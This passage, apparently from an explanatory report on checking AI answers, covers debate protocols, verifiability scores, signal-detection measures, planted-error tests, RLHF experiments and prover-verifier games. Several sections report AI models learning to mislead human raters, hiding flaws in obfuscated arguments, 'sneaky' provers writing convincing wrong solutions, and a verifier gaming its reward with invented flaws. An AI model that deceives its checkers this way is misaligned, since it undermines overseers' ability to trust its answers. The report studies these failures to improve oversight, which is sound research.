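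A 2024 protocol avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge, but this gives up the efficiency of examining only one branch. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep that efficiency. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is, it can't do this reliably, and its expected reward is close to zero.

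The tradeoff is that the protocol can reject honest arguments that depend delicately on many steps. In an argument with 100 independent steps that all have to be right, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. By contrast, a conclusion that needs only five of nine independent pieces of evidence to hold up is still more than 99.9% likely if each has a 90% chance of holding up. The protocol guarantees success for an honest prover only if small changes in the probabilities don't have large effects. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of this condition.

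In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but said she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She also pointed out that its condition excludes proofs in which every step must be correct. In reply to another comment, Irving said the protocol relies on the two AIs having similar knowledge and ability, since a stronger prover could hide a flaw from the estimator.

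### When checking costs more than redoing the work

A person whose check fails still has to find the right answer. Let *w* be the time it takes to do the work from scratch, *v* the time it takes to check the AI's answer, and *p* the chance that the answer passes. Checking first takes *v* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average, which is less than *w* only if

*v* < *pw*.

If the work takes six hours and 80% of answers pass, a check that takes more than 4.8 hours wastes time. This assumes the check is as reliable as doing the work. If it isn't, the person also has to allow for the harm from accepting a wrong answer.

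In the matrix example, whether checking takes less work than redoing the task depends on the task's size and the certainty required. Multiplying two 20 × 20 matrices takes 15,600 additions and multiplications. Each randomised test takes 2,340, so six tests take slightly fewer operations than redoing the multiplication, and seven take more. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the multiplication takes about two billion operations and a test about six million, so even 20 tests take only 6% as many operations as the multiplication.

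Barnes and Christiano note that anyone who can check enough steps to expose an obfuscated argument could skip the debate and check both sides' complete arguments.

Suppose that reading and assessing one trial for the migraine question takes half an hour. Answering the question from all twelve trials takes six hours, and so does fully confirming the aid's "yes", because the reader has to weigh the same trials. A registry search is much quicker and shows that the answer is one-sided, but it doesn't show whether the supplement works.

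## Measuring whether an aid helps people tell right from wrong

Overall accuracy can be the same for a reader who catches some of an aid's mistakes and one who accepts every answer. Suppose the aid answers 90% of questions correctly. A reader who accepts every answer without checking will also be right 90% of the time. Another reader might catch half of the mistakes but wrongly reject enough correct answers to end up with the same 90%.

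Users' opinions of an aid can be just as misleading. Epocrates summarises a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues had doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients. Of the doctors, 75% found the drafts safe and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload, but they sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. The study had only 20 doctors and 18 messages, four with errors in the draft, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Trust can also rise for no good reason, as it did when Ding and colleagues attached random links to answers.

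### A score that blind acceptance can't raise

Zhu and colleagues propose a balanced verifiability score. A rater first judges whether an answer is right from the answer alone. A rater, who may be the same one, then judges it again with the model's justification. The first judgement and the true answer together give four cells:

| Answer | First judgement | What a good justification does | Accuracy of a reader who accepts everything |
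|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | Keeps the rater convinced | 100% |
| Right | Reject | Changes the rater's mind | 100% |
| Wrong | Accept | Exposes the error | 0% |
| Wrong | Reject | Leaves the error visible | 0% |

The score is the average of the raters' accuracy in the four cells after they have read the justification:

score = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄) / 4.

The reader who accepts everything gets (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, however accurate the aid is. Someone who rejects everything or tosses a coin also gets 0.5. A perfect score is 1.

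### More accurate models, similar scores

For most of their tests, Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as raters. They conclude that post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, doesn't consistently improve the score. But in their tables, the final versions of two open models scored higher than the raw versions on all four sets of questions, by 0.05 to 0.13. More than half of each gain came from the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers. Most of each gain came from raters becoming much better at recognising right answers they would otherwise have rejected. The final versions' justifications did little to help them catch wrong ones.

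Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower. On general-knowledge exam questions, Grok-4 got 72% right and scored 0.54, barely better than accepting every answer. OLMo2-7B, a small open model, got 56% right and scored 0.65. The comparison is less reliable in maths, where DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of 200 competition problems right, so half of its score depends on about three wrong answers. An accurate model can still score well. Llama 4 Maverick got 90% of the same problems right and had the highest score, 0.83.

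Rewording the justifications didn't reliably help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite them as numbered steps, in formal prose or more briefly. All three versions lowered the score on school arithmetic and had small, mixed effects on competition maths. Making the least confident answers sound unsure typically raised the score by less than 0.02, and hedging every answer worked about as well. The models' confidence was often no lower when they were wrong, so it was a poor guide to which answers needed a warning.

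### Two methods that added outside information

The first successful method, *reflect-and-rephrase*, compares an answer with other attempts at the same question. A model identifies where they disagree and rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps, without changing the final answer. If one attempt at the migraine calculation gives a reduction of 33% and the others give 25%, the rewritten version would point out the division. The method raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 on both sets of maths problems for all three models tested. It did not work reliably on factual questions, perhaps because comparing unverified claims doesn't show which is true.

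For factual questions, *oracle-rephrase* adds a fact-check. A model lists the claims in the justification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges each one, and the rewritten version puts a note beside any claim that Claude found wrong or couldn't verify. Scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09, but raters still missed many errors. When they had accepted one model's wrong answer to a general-knowledge question before seeing any justification, they caught the error 29% of the time with the original justification and 51% of the time with the annotated one.

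Both methods depend on the quality of the added information. Several attempts by one model may share a mistake, and the fact-checker received only the question, the response and the claim, and no sources. Zhu and colleagues tested the rewritten justifications only on model raters, so we don't know how much the justifications would help people.

### Sensitivity and willingness to accept

An aid can change how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, or just make them more willing to accept. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that a reader rejects, and *F* the share of right answers that the reader rejects by mistake. Then

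sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*), and

criterion *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at about 1. A higher *d′* means that the reader tells right from wrong better. With *H* and *F* defined this way, a higher *c* means that the reader is more willing to accept.

Here are some invented results for two aids:

| Reader | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy if half the answers are wrong | Accuracy if a tenth are wrong |
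|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Aid A | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.52 | 67.5% | 81.5% |
| Aid B | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 | 85% | 85% |

Aid B helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, while Aid A only makes them accept more answers. Readers catch fewer mistakes with Aid A than without it. But if a tenth of the answers are wrong, Aid A seems to raise accuracy by more than 11 points, because most of the answers that readers now accept are right.

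In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, and this shift was larger when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity but had no effect on how much evidence they needed.

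Some aids improve sensitivity. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), 114 people dealt with problems under time pressure while an assistant sent them brief alerts. People were better at telling real problems from spurious ones when the assistant chose its alerts more carefully than a baseline assistant did, with no reliable change in how readily they reported a problem. The benefit was largest where people had known least beforehand, so a designer who tests an aid only on experts could underestimate how much it helps everyone else.

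*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that taking more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when it is less accurate. How willing people should be to accept an answer also depends on whether accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

### How far models can stand in for readers

Model raters are much cheaper than people, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether the two agree. They recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths and reading test, and used 40 answers to competition maths problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them.

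| Raters | Accuracy with the bare answer | Accuracy with the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models, replying at once | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models, reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The students were slightly less accurate with the justifications, but with roughly 140 judgements in each column, the drop amounts to about four judgements and could easily be chance. The 55% is low largely because the researchers chose the 40 answers so that quick model judgements of the bare answers would be wrong half the time.

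Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement between models and students as high, but it is weak evidence that models and people fall for the same bad justifications. In the two settings they went on to use, kappa was 0.48 for bare answers, with the models reasoning first, and 0.50 for answers with justifications, with the models replying at once. Raters this accurate would reach about 0.47 and 0.43 even if their mistakes were unrelated, assuming that each rater accepts half the answers.

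Models may react to explanations in the opposite way from people. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The reviews that exposed the error were always shown. The models caught at least 99% of the errors whether or not the recommendation came with an account of how an AI had checked it. But as the account became more detailed, the share of good recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, although sensitivity hardly changed.

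In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, by contrast, explanations made people accept more answers. The contrast is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and Chen and colleagues tested no people. Results also varied greatly by model. Qwen3-Next went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed by 8 and 11 points. Some of these false alarms happened because the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described. Adding the names reduced false alarms, but in three of the five models, false alarms still rose as the account grew longer.

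Layout probably also affects people and model raters differently. Zhou and colleagues found that interactive formats helped students locate faulty steps, while Zhu and colleagues found that numbered steps did not reliably help model raters. A designer who tested only on models might discard a format that helps people.

Model raters also seem least useful for omissions. In *One note in three* (2026), a panel of models reviewed suspected errors in AI-written medical notes and confirmed 32.2% of the dose errors and 24.6% of the fabrications, but only 6.1% of the omissions. The rate for omissions may be lower because more of them were false alarms, but the judges that Fox and colleagues tested missed real omissions.

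A reasonable compromise is to use models to discard weak designs and then test the remaining ones on people. If a designer relies on a model's verdicts, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) recommends accounting for the model's error rates. Suppose a model flags 30% of an aid's answers, and people check a sample and find that the model flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The share of wrong answers is then about (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 29%. That is close to the 30% flagged, but if the model had flagged 12%, the share of wrong answers would be about 3%.

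### A test with planted errors

The balanced score uses right and wrong answers to set questions, so it doesn't measure omission. A correct answer that leaves out a serious side effect simply counts as right. To find out which mistakes an aid helps people catch, a designer can plant several kinds and score each separately. For the migraine question, they might look like this:

| Kind of error | How to plant it | How a reader could catch it |
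|---|---|---|
| False claim | Say that Trial A's patients had 4 migraine days a month instead of 6 | Open the trial's report |
| Unsupported citation | Link the claim about Trial B to a paper on another supplement | Open the link |
| Broken step | Divide by 6 instead of 8 and report a 33% reduction | Redo the calculation |
| Omitted evidence | Leave out the eight trials that found no benefit and answer "yes" | Search a trial registry |
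| Shared corrupted source | Alter a figure in the copy that both the aid and its checker read | Find another copy |

Each flawed answer needs an intact version, and no reader should see both. The two should match in length and detail, or readers may recognise the flawed one by its style. Irons and colleagues had a model write plausible wrong answers and then edited them to resemble the right ones. Omissions are harder to match. Removing eight trials shortens the answer, so the designer may have to add background to restore its length. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions with faulty steps already marked.

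The answers without planted errors need checking too. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 cases in which a model judge had apparently raised a false alarm. In 22 of them, the judge had found a real error that nobody had planted.

The designer then assigns readers at random to judge the answers with or without the aid's links, steps and other checking features. Both groups should have ordinary web search, because they can't find an omitted trial in a closed set of documents. A third group that gets only the question would show whether people reach better conclusions with the aid than without any AI. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) used a control group without AI in an experiment on reporting illegal posts, and also recorded false reports of harmless posts. Participants who had seen AI errors learned about them afterwards. This debriefing is especially important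 when the false answers concern health.

For each answer, the designer records whether the reader accepted it, what error they pointed to, how long they took and what they finally concluded. The conclusion matters because people may notice an error and not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1 and a *c* of about 0.7. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21%) than after a correct one (17%). They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest, so two aids can be compared only if their planted errors are about the same size.

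A designer needs about 170 judgements of flawed answers in each group, for each kind of error, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught. If every reader judges ten flawed answers, two for each of five kinds of error, and ten intact ones, each group needs about 85 people, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Readers may also become more suspicious when half the answers are wrong. That probably affects how willing they are to accept an answer more than how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, so the false-alarm rate may not carry over to everyday use.

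An overall average could hide a complete failure on one kind of error. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers inserted faults into the work of medical AI agents. An automatic grader caught 91% of the faults overall but accepted all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

When evidence has been omitted, it also helps to ask readers how likely the supplement is to work. Their answers can be compared with the earlier Bayesian calculation, which gives about 99% from the four favourable trials alone and 5.5% from all twelve. A reader who becomes a little suspicious and says 90% is still far from the correct 5.5%.

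## Training models to write answers that can be checked

Citations, maps and second checks work on whatever answer a model writes. Developers can also train the model to write answers in which a reader could spot a mistake. The usual way of training a model may make mistakes harder to spot.

### When approval is the target

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to get high scores from the reward model. If raters overlook some mistakes, the first model can raise its score either by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

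*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People who could consult the story had three minutes to judge the answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to test it.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Mistaken judgements overall, before and after |
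|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The models had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. They also picked out real passages that favoured the wrong answer, which is the same flaw as in the migraine answer. The programming result is less surprising, because the reward there was only for passing the two easiest tests.

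In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued that bugs in the training may explain much of the effect. They report in their full post on ICLR Blogposts that the training software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story at all.

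A replication of the training used full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for the argument before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When the newer model was trained on the original experiment's shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the text missing from those stories accounts for most of the difference. But the researchers repeated only one of the three settings and had no people judge the outputs. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

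*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real raters don't have time to check long documents. That describes RLHF in general poorly, but it fairly describes someone rating the migraine answer from its four links. Such a rater can't see the other eight trials, so they can reward only how convincing the answer is.

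### A helpful writer, a deceptive writer and a checker

An alternative is to reward a model for convincing a checker that is learning to resist deception. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes this idea from interactive proofs. In one of its tasks, a small verifier has to determine whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and a stronger prover is trained to make it answer "yes" whether or not the sign is there. The prover learns to send the position of the plus sign, and the verifier learns to look there. If the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the most convincing position it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

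The verifier must choose a way of checking before the prover chooses what to send. If the prover had to commit first, the verifier could adapt to anything informative in its messages, so the prover would do best to send nothing useful. The verifier must also choose its method before it sees the question, or it could memorise the answer and ignore the prover.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to school maths problems at OpenAI. The prover came from the GPT-4 family and played two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it had to write correct solutions, and in the "sneaky" role it had to write wrong ones that looked right. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round went as follows:

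1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trains in both roles to write solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training material, and both models start the next round from their original state.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. For a solution 2 points above the average, it works like this:

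| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 points above average | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, 2 points above average | −2 | +2 |
| Correct or wrong, at or below average | −1 | −1 |

A reward that put correctness before persuasiveness worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles under this reward, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking any maths.

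The aim is to train a verifier and a helpful prover that meet two conditions. The function correct(*x*, *z*) is 1 if solution *z* gives the right answer to problem *x*, and 0 otherwise. The verifier's score, *v*(*x*, *z*), ranges from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), and *h*(*x*) is the helpful prover's solution.

- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, correct(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
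- **Soundness:** for every problem *x* and every solution *z* that a prover of the same kind could write, if correct(*x*, *z*) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0.

Real models meet these conditions only approximately. Kirchner and colleagues tested soundness by training new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, but no test can cover every possible attack.

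### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check, giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. They first tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them.

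With the game, the contractors got faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. They also seemed to get worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Because 45 seconds is very little time, the experiment doesn't show how much the training would help a careful reader.

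Training the prover to write answers that can be checked made it less accurate. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*.

The verifier's size mattered too. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. One as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool in later rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

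Models that never played the game show signs of a similar tension. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and tested whether they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped the weak models less (a correlation of −0.39). The two most accurate, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, ranked 11th and 9th for helpfulness. But the next two, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third, so an accurate model's reasoning can still be useful to a weaker one.

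### Solving first, explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem in any way and another could make the solution readable. Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a *solver* solely to get right answers, then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's work as a clear solution and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, given the right answer so that it can avoid it, writes convincing solutions with wrong answers, and a small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

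During training, each translator writes four versions of a solution, and the software rescales the verifier's scores so that they average zero with a variance of 1. The rewards are:

- −2 for failing at the role, which means changing the solver's answer or, for the sneaky translator, giving the right one;
- −2 for a version that scores at or below the average;
- otherwise the rescaled score, with a minus sign if the ordinary translator is explaining a wrong answer.

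The minus sign should discourage the translator from making the solver's mistakes convincing. But with four versions, a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7, so an above-average case for a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than a below-average one, which gets a penalty of 2.

Kim and Lee also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier chooses first and anticipates how the translators will respond. The players are at an equilibrium if and only if three conditions hold: the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts all of the translator's correct solutions, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that anyone could write. Completeness no longer requires the solver's answers to be right.

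In the proof, the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium because a perfect verifier would make none. If the verifier would accept some wrong solution, the sneaky translator could gain by writing that solution. If the ordinary translator had changed an answer, it could gain by changing it back. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, which may not be true when the verifier is a small model, and training isn't guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

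These are the accuracies on 1,024 school maths problems:

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. But the translator's prompt includes the solver's answer and an instruction to finish with it, so the translator can match the solver's accuracy by doing little more than copying.

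The 22.3% is also a weak basis for comparison. It comes from Kim and Lee's altered version of the ordinary game, which they stopped at round 4. Its prover had to write a finished solution without working through the problem first, and they acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the low score. The gap is much larger than the one between 60% and 80% in the OpenAI experiment. Both the solver and the translator were versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and the verifier was a 2024 model about a fifth of that size.

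Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call the translator "faithful", but in their experiment that means only that it kept the solver's answer. They prompt the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

One of their published samples shows why a test with people matters. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before the game, the translator wrote that 3 × 42 = 126 and that 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it stated the two figures, 42 yesterday and 126 today, and answered "168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translator stated the same two figures and answered "126". Training had removed the only step that separated the right solution from the wrong one. Most readers can add 42 and 126 themselves, but in a harder problem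 the missing step might be the one they most need.

### What the training needs

Both versions of the game need problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on such problems would also write more checkable answers to other questions, but they didn't test this. They suggest that without an answer key, the verifier could rely on signals such as consistency and convincingness, but rewarding convincingness would bring back the problem with RLHF.

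Some tasks don't need an answer key because people can write down how to check an answer. Zhang and colleagues describe Self-Proving Models, which have to convince a fixed verifier that people specified by hand. Expert grading can also replace an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, trained a verifier to predict the scores, and then trained a model to write proofs that the verifier scored highly.

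At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether each reported flaw was real. As scored by that model, the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The proof-writing model also graded its own proofs, and about a quarter of its reward depended on the accuracy of those grades. Using a great deal of computing power, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics competition, according to expert graders, compared with 90 for the best human.

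In the last two stages of training, software labelled the proofs without human help, marking a proof correct if repeated checks found no real flaw. This is reasonable for a proof, because everything needed to judge it is on the page, but the migraine answer would also pass these checks.

More training wouldn't solve this. Suppose only four trials have tested a second supplement, and all four found a benefit. An aid could answer "yes" with four accurate quotations for both supplements. The verifier must accept that answer for the second supplement (completeness) and reject it for the first (soundness). But if it sees only the question and the answer, and has no other information about either supplement, it can't tell the two cases apart.

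Correct labels are also hard to get. A developer could take them from systematic reviews, but reviews are expensive, and a review that missed the same eight trials would train the verifier to accept the wrong answer. When experts who have read all the evidence still disagree, there may be no agreed label to train on.
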